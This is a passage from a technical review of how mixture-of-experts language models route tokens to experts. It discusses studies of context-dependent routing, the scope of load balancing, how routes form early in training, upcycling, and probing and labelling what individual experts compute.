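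Ye and colleagues studied how Qwen3-30B-A3B routes a single token, the colon. They generated text in which the colon marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or explanation, or separated hours from minutes, and traced the top-ranked expert in all 48 layers for 500 occurrences. The three uses followed visibly different paths. The differences might reflect the colon's function, as Ye and colleagues argue, or just the surrounding text, since the colon in a type annotation always appears in code and the colon in a time always appears between digits.

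### Word senses

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, controlled the surrounding words better. They took 1,000 sentence pairs from a benchmark in which both sentences contain the same word, used either in the same sense or in two different senses, such as "carry" in carrying camping gear and in sound that carries over water. They asked each model to define the word in its context and supplied the start of the answer, ending with the word itself. The words just before the measured token were therefore always the same, and information about the word's sense could reach that token only through attention to the earlier sentence.

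To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected the overlap for chance:

score = (o − k²/E) / (k − k²/E)

Here o is the number of experts that the two occurrences share, and k²/E is the number expected if the model picked k of E experts at random for each. The score is 0 at chance level and 1 when all k experts match. In all six models, from DeepSeek-V2-Lite to DeepSeek-R1, pairs of occurrences scored higher when the word had the same sense in both than when the senses differed. The gap was widest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1.

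The effect is reliable but small, with gaps of a few hundredths when averaged over layers. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, a gap of 0.05 would mean that two occurrences of a word in the same sense share, on average, 0.4 more experts than two in different senses. Sentences that use a word in different senses also tend to be about different subjects, so the test shows that the earlier sentence affects the route, but not whether the sense or the subject is responsible.

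Olson and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the sentence the same and changing the word. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with either the close synonym "splendid" or "notable", which changes the meaning. In every model, the close synonym shared more experts with the original word. This result is weaker evidence for an effect of context, because synonyms tend to have similar embeddings, so a router that used no context could produce the same result.

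The effect reportedly grows with model size in general, except in Llama-4-Scout. But the comparison covers only six models from three families, which also differ in number of experts and training, so the trend can't be attributed to size.

A much-simplified model gives a more dramatic result. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" and report that the two paths differ by 86 percent. Within a layer, their model selects 4 of 1,024 tiny experts in each of three successive rounds. The overlaps in those rounds were 14.3, 14.3 and 33.3 percent, which correspond to one, one and two shared experts out of four. They compared only this pair of phrases, without a second phrase about a river bank, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the change of sense. The model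 has about 80 million parameters, was trained only on Wikipedia articles, and uses an unusual router that compares directions in a 64-dimensional space. The result shows that a word's path can differ this much between two contexts, but not how often that happens in a large language model.

### OpenMoE's contrary result

These findings conflict with the claim by Xue and colleagues that routing in OpenMoE is independent of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick believe insufficient training explains the discrepancy, but they ran no experiment to test this.

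OpenMoE was a weak model, which could explain its token preferences, but DeepSeekMoE had the same preferences, and OpenMoE's persisted when its training data and objective changed. *Semantic Parallelism* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to serve MoE models, relies on the same pattern in two newer and far more capable models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reports that a given token activates a narrow, stable subset of experts across contexts, so a table of past routes can predict future ones. Depth is not an obvious explanation either, since the OpenMoE plots come from the third of four evenly spaced MoE layers, at least halfway through the model.

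Much of the conflict between the claims disappears when they are expressed in numbers. In the programs that Hayashi and colleagues compared, a token whose context had drifted for 200 steps still shared 3.6 of 8 experts with its counterpart, compared with 0.25 under uniform random selection. That overlap is enough to give the token a few experts it is often routed to, even though more than half of its experts have changed. Repeating the same-token test on successive checkpoints of one model would show whether context gains influence during training.

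### Languages and subjects

Translations offer another way to separate the two influences, because they keep the meaning and change nearly all the tokens. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar and colleagues ran parallel sentences in English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE. They averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens in each sentence and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each translation's average with the English one. They adjusted the divergence because routers concentrate their probabilities on fewer experts in later layers.

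The routing divergence between translations is high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. A router that followed token IDs alone would treat a Chinese sentence and its English translation differently in every layer. The low divergence in the middle layers indicates that routing there depends on something the two versions share. The rise at the end fits the model's task of producing the next token in a particular language. In the last layers, tokens from the same non-English sentence also share far more experts than tokens from the same English sentence do, which suggests that the models have only a few experts for writing in those languages.

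The U-shape has exceptions. In OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, most languages lack it, although French and Chinese show it clearly. Phi-3.5-MoE sends all languages to the same few experts in its first layer, and Bandarkar and colleagues could not find out why. Because routing is averaged over a whole sentence, a layer that used all its experts evenly would also show low divergence, even if its routing did not reflect shared meaning. That is unlikely to explain the low divergence, which is linked to how well the models handle a language. Bambara, which they handle very poorly, keeps a high divergence at every depth. Across languages, the closer the middle-layer routing is to the routing for English, the better the model answers questions about the same passages. The correlation between divergence and accuracy is between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and between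 −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

Bandarkar and colleagues compared how English medical and mathematical texts are routed with how general text is routed. The routes diverged most in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages, though the effect was weaker. A study that looks only at the first or last layer could therefore miss most domain specialization. Part of the divergence may come from format, because the two specialized datasets consist of instructions and the general one consists of ordinary sentences.

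They also found that no expert specialized both in a subject and in non-English text. To count as specialized in this comparison, an expert had to run on at least 30 percentage points more of the specialized tokens than of the general ones. This condition is so strict that only 9 of the 512 experts in layers 4 to 19 of gpt-oss-20b met it for mathematics, and two groups that small could easily have no members in common by chance.

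### Prompts and generated text

If hidden states in the middle layers reflect meaning, two solutions to the same mathematics problem might use the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT, a student mathematics competition, and solutions written by 60 language models. They recorded how three MoE models routed the solutions. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of the selections, and compared these sets by Jaccard overlap.

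When two different models wrote solutions to the same problem, the routes for those solutions overlapped by about 60 percent. The overlap was at least as high when one model wrote solutions to two different problems, and much higher when one model solved the same problem twice. This pattern held at all depths. So how a model writes affects the route about as much as which problem it is solving.

The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret. If an MoE model used all its experts equally, it would take 80 percent of them to account for 80 percent of the selections, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67 percent. Real sets are smaller because the model selects some experts more often than others, but the overlap expected by chance cannot be calculated without their sizes. The comparisons also varied only one thing at a time, so there is no figure for different models solving different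 problems. Every text was a solution to a competition problem, so the result does not show whether mathematics as a whole uses different experts from law.

Routing can also change between reading a prompt and writing the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of requests that differed in one respect, such as the concept to be explained or the language in which to solve a problem. While the model processed the prompts, expert usage within each pair was nearly identical, which is unsurprising if the two requests share most of their words. Once it began to answer, usage stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

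In gpt-oss-20b, they found that a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used the same experts in the late layers while the model was reading them, but expert use diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question. To test how general the overlap during reading was, they ranked the 32 experts in each late layer by their use on one handwritten paragraph and removed all but the top 12. Doing this in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts about four different topics by less than 10 percent. The error rose substantially when the text included a generated answer, so the removed experts mattered for writing.

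They suspect the cause is that gpt-oss-20b begins its replies in a fixed way, with a standard marker and a phrase such as "We need to". If the last layers are already preparing this opening, their hidden states will be alike whatever the prompt is about, and by Proposition 1 so will the routes. This would explain why the overlap shrinks when they remove the chat formatting, and why ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning first, has no comparable overlap. However, the explanation is incomplete, because the expert counts cover all the tokens in a prompt and the fixed opening follows only the last one.

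A shared opening would matter most for studies that record routing only at the end of the prompt, such as *The Illusion of Specialization*. However, that study used other models, and the effect may be weaker in them.

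## How load balancing and training history shape the division of labour

Two models with the same architecture and training data can divide tokens among their experts differently. The load-balancing loss rules out or penalizes some divisions. The division a model learns also depends on the experts' initial weights and the first few thousand training steps.

### Balancing within a small batch

A large training run splits each batch over many GPUs, and each GPU processes a micro-batch of only a few sequences. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training software computes the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averages the results. A micro-batch often comes from a single source, so the loss pushes the router to spread one kind of text over all the experts.

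Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 1, and a batch consists of one micro-batch of code and one of prose. The router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4, each time with near certainty.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Balancing loss (with α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code micro-batch | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2 |
| Prose micro-batch | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
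| Both together | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

The load is perfectly even over the whole batch, but the two local losses average 2. A router that spread both kinds of text evenly across the experts would have a loss of 1, whether computed locally or over the whole batch. With the usual α of 0.01, specialization adds 0.01 to the training loss at this layer, so the division lasts only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than that. The penalty also grows with the number of domains. If D equally common domains each had their own equal group of experts, the local loss would be D.

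The gradients differ too. When the load is even over the whole batch, every fᵢ is 1/E, and the loss reduces to the sum of the average probabilities, which is always 1. The loss then has no gradient, so it doesn't discourage the router from distributing a single document's tokens unevenly. In the code micro-batch, f is 0.5 for experts 1 and 2 and zero for the others, so the local loss pushes code away from the two experts that have begun to handle it.

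The loss depends only on how many tokens each expert receives, so it would penalize a router that always sent brackets and operators to experts 1 and 2, because a page of code would overload those experts. Local balancing discourages any division, by topic or vocabulary, that makes the load uneven within a document. It barely penalizes divisions into categories that every document contains in similar proportions, such as punctuation and articles. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found patterns for tokens but hardly any for domains.

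### Balancing over the whole batch

To fix this, Qiu and colleagues add up the counts fᵢ from all GPUs before computing the loss. Each GPU has to send only one number per expert. If the GPUs must work through a batch in several rounds, a buffer accumulates the counts across rounds. They trained three sizes of model with narrow and wide balancing.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Test perplexity |
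|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 |

Global balancing also changed the routing. With local balancing, no expert ran on more than 15 percent of the tokens in the code or mathematics test sets, and most experts ran equally often on English literature. With global balancing, many experts ran on more than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens, compared with under 7 percent for uniform routing. Both routers processed the same texts, so the training method must account for the change. The change could still consist largely of stronger preferences for certain words, since local balancing suppresses those too. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured specialization mainly by selection frequency, without more rigorous validation.

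Global balancing also estimates the load from far more tokens, which might have helped just by reducing noise. To check, they computed the loss on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost the same as with full global balancing, so the variety of the text matters much more than the number of tokens. Cutting the weight of the local loss to a half or an eighth worked less well, leaving perplexity above 8.15.

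Local balancing keeps the GPUs evenly busy, because different GPUs hold different experts. In the 43-billion-parameter model, each training step took 5.8 percent longer with global balancing. Adding a local balancing loss, weighted at 1 percent of the global loss, reduced the delay to 2.6 percent and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

DeepSeek's *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a method that adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k selection and adjusts it according to the expert's recent load. Balancing therefore adds no gradient that competes with the one from the prediction error. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares a 16-billion-parameter model balanced this way with one trained on an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the main objective. On three domains of the Pile, the patterns of expert load were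 more distinct in the model without the auxiliary loss.

That comparison changes both the balancing method and its scope, because the bias method balances load over a whole batch while the auxiliary loss balances it within each sequence. The engineers therefore trained smaller models with an auxiliary loss computed over the whole batch.

| Validation loss | 1-billion-parameter models | 3-billion-parameter models |
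|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss within each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Auxiliary loss over the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Bias, no auxiliary loss | 2.253 | 2.080 |

Widening the scope closed the whole gap, so the auxiliary loss itself was harmless. Conversely, Qiu and colleagues found that the bias method did badly when they updated it from only 4 sequences (perplexity 8.521) and well when they used 512 (8.080). But a wide scope allows experts to develop domain preferences without ensuring that they will. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, had the lowest mean isolation of the five models in *DBES*.

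### Why the router loses sight of the domain

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Proposition 2 offers a mathematical reason for the effect of narrow balancing. It models the hidden states in a batch as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is a component that all the tokens share and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. The ξᵢ are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero. The proposition also simplifies the balancing loss to the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and a perfectly even split:

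‖(1/N) Σ softmax(Phᵢ) − (1/E)𝟏‖²

Here 𝟏 is a list of E ones. The last assumption is that all logits are small, which makes the softmax nearly linear. Each probability is then about 1/E plus 1/E times the amount by which that expert's logit exceeds the average. Averaging over the tokens cancels the ξᵢ, leaving only the effect of μ. The loss can be close to its minimum only if the entries of Pμ are nearly equal across experts. Since adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking, the router in effect ignores μ.

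For example, take two experts with router rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the shared component μ be (0.2, 0). Then μ raises expert 1's logit by 0.2 on every token, which biases routing toward expert 1. If training changes the rows to (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), μ adds 0.1 to both logits, and the route depends only on the second entry of the hidden state.

In a micro-batch of code, μ includes what the code tokens have in common, and in a micro-batch of prose, what the prose tokens have in common. A router that has to ignore both also has to ignore the difference between them, which it needs to tell code from prose. In a mixed batch, that difference belongs to the ξᵢ, and the router can use it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe the problem slightly differently, saying that the shared direction keeps changing from one small batch to the next, which prevents the router from finding the informative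 directions. They present this as a possible explanation of Qiu and colleagues' result and did not train models to test it.

The proposition describes a router that learns only to balance load. A real model also has to predict text, so they expect the shared direction to shrink but not vanish. The assumption of small logits is also doubtful for a trained router that strongly favours a few experts.

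Evidence from finished models suggests that an auxiliary load-balancing loss may lead the router to suppress the direction that tokens' hidden states share. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an auxiliary loss, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not, and the router gives little weight to the shared direction. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base or Moonlight, which were trained without an auxiliary loss. But both models also used a different optimizer, Muon, and in Trinity-Mini-Base the hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared direction to suppress.

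### A test with known domains

Ordinary training data has no correct routing to judge a router against. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a test case that has one, using equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Their basic model has one layer with 32 experts and selects four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

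Digits, punctuation and many names occur in every language. To set these apart, Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the language from a single token alone, and counted a token as domain-specific if the classifier was correct and confident. Their reference router restricts each domain-specific token to the four experts for its language and lets the model learn where to send the rest. Forcing every token to follow its language gave a higher loss than ordinary learned routing. Forcing only about half of them gave a lower loss than any learned router in the study, so even with eight cleanly separated languages, the best division they found was only partly by domain.

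They used two measures, with fᵢ as expert i's fraction of the load:

purity = average over experts of the largest share of the expert's tokens that comes from one language

utilization = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/E)

Purity counts only the domain-specific tokens. An expert that receives 70 percent Thai, 20 percent Hindi and 10 percent Arabic contributes 0.7. Utilization is 1 when the load is even. If four experts carried 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the load, utilization would be 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80.

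Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions of the model with four balancing methods, varying the strength of balancing and the number of sequences balanced together. Each sequence held 8,192 tokens in one language. When balancing covered a single sequence, weakening the balancing loss raised purity and lowered utilization in an almost linear trade-off. When it covered more sequences, models could have both high purity and high utilization. The choice of method made little difference when balancing covered many sequences.

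Capping the number of tokens an expert may take removed most of this benefit. The cap applies to the tokens being processed at the time, so an expert that specializes in Thai overflows on a Thai sequence. Under a strict cap, loss was lowest with strong balancing over few sequences, and experts specialized little. Caps like those in Switch Transformers may therefore have limited specialization in early models as much as the balancing loss did.

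The trade-off also depends on the experts' size and position. When the experts were smaller and more numerous, the best models used them less evenly. In an eight-layer version, the first MoE layer had low purity under every setting, and the last had the highest purity. Missing context can't explain the low values, because purity is calculated only from tokens whose language can be identified without context.

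This reliance on distinctive tokens also limits the testbed, because a router could reach high purity from token IDs alone. The results show how far balancing lets experts concentrate on a group of tokens, but not whether subjects written in the same language would separate as well.

Falke and colleagues also trained a model with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary data, balancing load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in every case, but the loss fell as the scope widened, and it fell most on specialized text such as arXiv papers and mathematics. One would expect this if wider balancing produced better domain experts, but they inferred the specialization from the loss rather than measuring it in this model.

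### Routes form early

OpenMoE's routes for the tokens "ed" and "an" hardly changed between checkpoints, even after its developers cut the share of code in the data from about 52 to 20 percent and switched to a different training objective. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the same tendency over a whole dataset with router saturation:

saturation at time t = average over tokens of (experts selected both at t and at the end of training) / k

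After 1 percent of OLMoE's training, or 20 billion tokens, saturation had reached about 60 percent in the most settled layers, meaning that a token there already went to about five of its eight final experts. After 40 percent of training, saturation in those layers was about 80 percent, or between six and seven of the eight. Chance would give 12.5 percent. Later layers settled sooner, and layer 0 was by far the slowest. The top-ranked expert took longer to settle than the set of eight.

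The proposed cause is a feedback loop between router and experts. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026), which proposes extra losses to sharpen specialization, gives a formal version. In its simplest form, suppose that expert i would have loss ℓᵢ on a token, and that the training loss is the average weighted by the router's probabilities, L = Σ pᵢℓᵢ. The gradient for expert i's logit is then

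pᵢ(ℓᵢ − L)

Gradient descent raises the logit of every expert whose loss is below the average. With two equally likely experts and losses of 1.9 and 2.0, the average loss L is 1.95 and the gradients for their logits are −0.025 and +0.025, so the better expert becomes more likely. It then receives more tokens of this kind and learns from them, which increases its advantage. Real models add up the experts' outputs before computing a loss, so no expert has its own loss, but gradient descent still favours an expert whose output is more useful than another's.

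Load balancing keeps this loop from collapsing a layer onto a few experts, but an expert's small early lead on one kind of token can still grow into a fixed route. OpenMoE describes the later stage, in which sending a token away from the expert that has learned to handle it raises the loss, so training pushes the token back to that expert.

*Grouter* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. Abruptly randomizing the routes did little harm early in training, when routing still fluctuated and the experts were much alike. Later, the model was far more sensitive to routing errors, and occasional misrouted tokens caused gradient spikes. The experts had become too different to replace one another, but this does not show whether they differed by domain.

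Routing that settles early is a disadvantage when training text is scarce. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that routing stabilized early in all their MoE models, so each expert kept learning from much the same small part of the data. In a layer that selects 4 of 64 experts, an average expert receives one sixteenth of the tokens. Among models with 80 million active parameters, MoE models began to perform worse when the data was repeated four times, while dense models could train on more than eight repetitions with little damage.

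If routes form early, correcting the balancing loss late should help less. Qiu and colleagues changed its scope during a run of 100,000 steps.

| Sequences balanced together | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

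Even switching at step 10,000, with nine tenths of training left, recovered only 54 percent of the difference. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the router had already settled. The last row complicates this conclusion, because a late return to local balancing removed nearly all the benefit of the first 50,000 steps. Established routes evidently can change if the loss penalizes them strongly enough. They seem to persist when nothing penalizes them, as in OpenMoE, where the old assignments remained as useful under the new data and objective.

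### Mixtral and the effect of starting from copies

Upcycling gives the feedback loop nothing to work with at first. If every expert is a copy of the same FFN and the selected weights sum to one, the layer's output is

y = Σ wᵢ FFN(h) = FFN(h)

whichever experts run. The prediction error therefore gives the router no reason to prefer one expert to another. As *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) explains, the copies start to diverge only because the router sends them different tokens. They also start from an FFN that already handles every kind of text, so the early differences between them are small.

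The usual explanation for Mixtral's even routing is that its experts reportedly began as copies from the dense model Mistral. Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a dense model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with an MoE model trained from scratch. The model from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and then pulled ahead. This is consistent with copied experts staying stuck near one solution, but the test measured performance, not expert specialization, and the upcycled model also inherited some poor settings from the dense one.

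The rival explanation is that preferences are hard to see when a layer has only a few large experts. A layer that selects 2 of 8 experts has only 28 possible combinations, while a layer in OLMoE has 4.4 billion.

Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, provide the most direct evidence on this, because all their MoE models have Mixtral's layout of eight experts with two selected. They trained one model from scratch, one from plain copies, and one from copies in which they had reset half of each expert's parameters to random values. They recorded which experts processed Japanese text, English text and code. In the model from scratch and the one with partly reset experts, certain experts received clearly more of certain kinds of text. Eight large experts can therefore divide text by domain, at least when the domains differ this much in vocabulary, although Mixtral's routing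 was nearly uniform even for code.

The plain copies, however, did not behave like Mixtral. With a balancing loss pooled over all layers, two experts ran on everything and most of the others were idle or nearly idle, whereas Mixtral uses all eight about equally. Balancing each layer separately reduced this imbalance. Plain copying can therefore prevent domain routing in a layer of Mixtral's shape, but the experiment did not reproduce Mixtral's routing pattern.

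It also shows that a model with domain routing can perform worse than one without it. Over 12 tests, the model trained from scratch averaged 34.5, plain copies 37.4 and partly reset copies 40.3. The plain copies benefited from the dense model's earlier training, and here that benefit outweighed their lack of specialization. *Skywork-MoE* (2024) describes an attempt to avoid identical copies by first training separate dense models on different data, including Chinese, English and code. After 90 billion tokens, the resulting loss was less than 0.01 lower than with plain copies. Developers still try to make the copies differ. *Marco-MoE* (2026) cuts the dense FFN into slices to make small experts and then resets part of each copy, on the grounds that plain copying makes experts less likely to diversify.

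Upcycling is thus a plausible cause of Mixtral's even routing, which expert count alone is unlikely to explain. Narrow balancing is another possible cause, since Qiu and colleagues found that it can flatten domain preferences even in models with many small experts. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare upcycled models with models trained from scratch, with few and many experts of each kind, all under the same balancing scope.

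## What the experts compute

Counting the tokens that reach an expert doesn't show what the expert does with them. Three studies from 2026 go beyond such counts, and all three reject the idea that experts must specialize either by domain or by token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in mathematical markup. Lasy and colleagues study the router's choices instead, and conclude that an expert handles a collection of unrelated features. Zhou and colleagues find that individual neurons specialize by domain, and that these neurons are scattered across experts that serve several domains.

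### Concepts in single neurons

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because several features share each one. Since an expert processes only some of the tokens, it may have fewer features to store and less need for superposition.

Toy models show that sparse routing does not remove superposition altogether. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), each toy model had 100 input features and ten experts. Across 100 models trained from ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically, 387 represented one, and 152 represented two or more, which makes at most about seven such features per model on average. Experts did not always run when a feature they represented this way appeared. Those with one such feature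 ran on 67 percent of inputs in which it was the only active feature, but on 18 percent of inputs in which it was one of several.

To test real language models, Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which measures how well a concept can be detected from the activations of a few neurons. They chose 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a markup language used for scientific papers), 20 programming constructs such as loops and comments, and 10 properties of the text such as capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They then found the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on only those neurons. They repeated this for k from 1 to 64 in six MoE and six dense models. In each model they tried every layer and every expert, and kept the best result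 for each concept.

They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision P (the fraction of "yes" answers that are right) and recall R (the fraction of true cases found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

MoE experts scored higher than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. The gap was widest at k = 1, where a single neuron in an MoE expert often gave a nearly perfect score. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters. MoE models with sparser routing tended to score higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs a quarter. However, Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each, compared with 768 in Qwen3's, so expert size could explain part of that difference.

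The method favors MoE models for reasons unrelated to their neurons. Each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If 95 percent of these were examples of the concept, a classifier that labeled every token as an example would have an F1 of 0.97. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already filtered the tokens, but they do not describe rebalancing examples and non-examples. MoE models also had more chances of a high score, because OLMoE has 1,024 experts and OLMo-7B has 32 layers. An average OLMoE expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, with a quarter of those set aside for the test, so the best of 1,024 scores is probably partly due to luck.

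A high score shows that one neuron is enough to detect a concept, but it doesn't establish monosemanticity, because the same neuron may also respond to other things. For example, a neuron that fired on both loops and Spanish verbs would detect loops perfectly in a sample of program code.

### One label per expert

Herbst and colleagues argue that monosemantic neurons, which each represent one concept, make it possible to interpret whole experts. If most of an expert's neurons are monosemantic and the router sends it related inputs, the expert as a whole should perform a recognizable task. Lasy and colleagues dispute that the router sends each expert related inputs. An expert could consist entirely of monosemantic neurons and still have dozens of unrelated functions.

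To label an expert, Herbst and colleagues first found the passages on which it acts most strongly. They measured its effect on a token as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. They divided 2 million tokens of the Pile into passages of 32 tokens and took the 40 passages where this effect peaked highest. A language model read 20 of them, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each peak, and described the expert's role in 3 to 12 words. The same language model, with different instructions, then judged whether the description fitted ten more of the top passages and ten passages from other experts in the layer.

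They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and they grouped the roles into four kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Morphological | An expert in OLMoE's layer 1 continues chemical and biological terms with endings such as "-amine" and "-ase" |
| Syntactic | An expert in ERNIE's layer 15 acts on conjunctions and promotes likely continuations, such as "like" after "and" |
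| Semantic | An expert in OLMoE's layer 4 works mostly in patents and legal documents and promotes "patents" and "inventor" |
| Operational | An expert in OLMoE's layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX |

Some experts have very narrow roles, such as one in layer 44 of Qwen3 that responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the semantic experts come close to what other researchers call domain experts, so their "task experts" do not entirely replace domain specialization.

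The labels describe only a small part of what each expert does. Two million tokens make 62,500 passages, and an OLMoE expert with an average load would run at least once in nearly all of them, but its label and F1 rest on the 0.06 percent in which it acts most strongly. The instructions also called for a "single, precise hypothesis" and a common thread through all the examples, which discourages the language model from reporting two roles.

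In one of the failures that Herbst and colleagues analyse, a language model labelled an expert in OLMoE's layer 11 as predicting the second half of common abbreviations, because 11 of the expert's 20 passages contained "i.e." But the expert also completed "An" as "Answers", "j" as "jungle" and "N" as "Nissen", and it continued file paths and web addresses. The label fitted only three of the ten test passages, which gave an F1 of 0.46. A broader label, such as completing a string from its first character or two, might have covered most of these cases, so the expert may well have had a single task that the language model described too narrowly.

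Other labels describe more than one role. One ERNIE expert is labelled "Sub-word segments within taxonomic names and the Wikipedia metadata term 'created'", and another's label combines the preposition "for" with digits in mathematical expressions. Several labels in ERNIE's layer 4 are nearly interchangeable. One mentions the middles of words in technical terms, web addresses and proper nouns, and another mentions the middles of words in proper nouns, scientific terms and identifiers. Such labels can be accurate without identifying how an expert differs from its neighbours.

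A label can have a good F1 without identifying what the expert responds to. The label for one expert in OLMoE's layer 9 refers to names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, and has an F1 of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues found that the expert responds to letter patterns such as "iy", "az" and "awa" and promotes similar-looking fragments. It also ran on part of the brand name "GuruFocus". The label scored well because the letter patterns are common in those names.

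### Testing the labels and comparing input with output

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on new text. They picked ten experts at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, and a language model used each expert's label alone to write 20 short texts. Each text has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In a sentence about the elephant in the room, for example, the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

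They then ranked the layer's 64 experts by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each expert's output adds to the score of the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. Ranking first is therefore better evidence that the label describes the expert's output.

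Experts ran consistently on the texts written for them, so the labels predict some of the routing. On texts written for other experts, the labelled expert was inactive in 80 percent of cases, but this does not show selectivity, because an average OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5 percent of tokens. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but direct logit attribution calculates contributions from a normal run without changing the expert, and it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. An expert with two roles would also pass the test if its label described only one of them.

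Their divergence scores for three of the experts show that an expert's inputs and outputs can differ in how specialized they are:

| Expert in OLMoE | Routing score, 10 → 5,000 clusters | Functional score, 10 → 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets, layer 15 | 0.012 → 0.065 | 0.049 → 0.349 |
| Role-playing games, layer 14 | 0.028 → 0.102 | 0.106 → 0.417 |
| Letter patterns in names, layer 9 | 0.112 → 0.176 | 0.033 → 0.130 |

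The bracket expert receives many kinds of token from mathematical markup but promotes only a few closely related ones. The name expert receives an unusual selection of tokens and promotes varied fragments. It would rank as the most specialized of the three in a study of routing alone, but last in a study of outputs alone. Scores tend to rise with finer clusters for almost any expert, but the difference between the two columns does not depend on that rise.

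### Unrelated features in one expert

Text contains far more narrow categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The domain specialization hypothesis is that each expert handles similar categories, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. The superposed specialization hypothesis, which they favour, is that each expert handles largely unrelated categories.

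A linear router can easily produce the second arrangement. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for electronic components and (0, 1) for injuries. An expert whose row in the router matrix is (1, 1) gets a logit of 1 in both cases, even though the two states are orthogonal.

Their first argument for superposed specialization is that two features that share an expert interfere less if they rarely occur together. Suppose each feature occurs on 1 percent of tokens. If the features are independent, they coincide on 0.01 percent of tokens. If they are so closely related that each appears on half of the other's tokens, they coincide on 0.5 percent, or 50 times as often.

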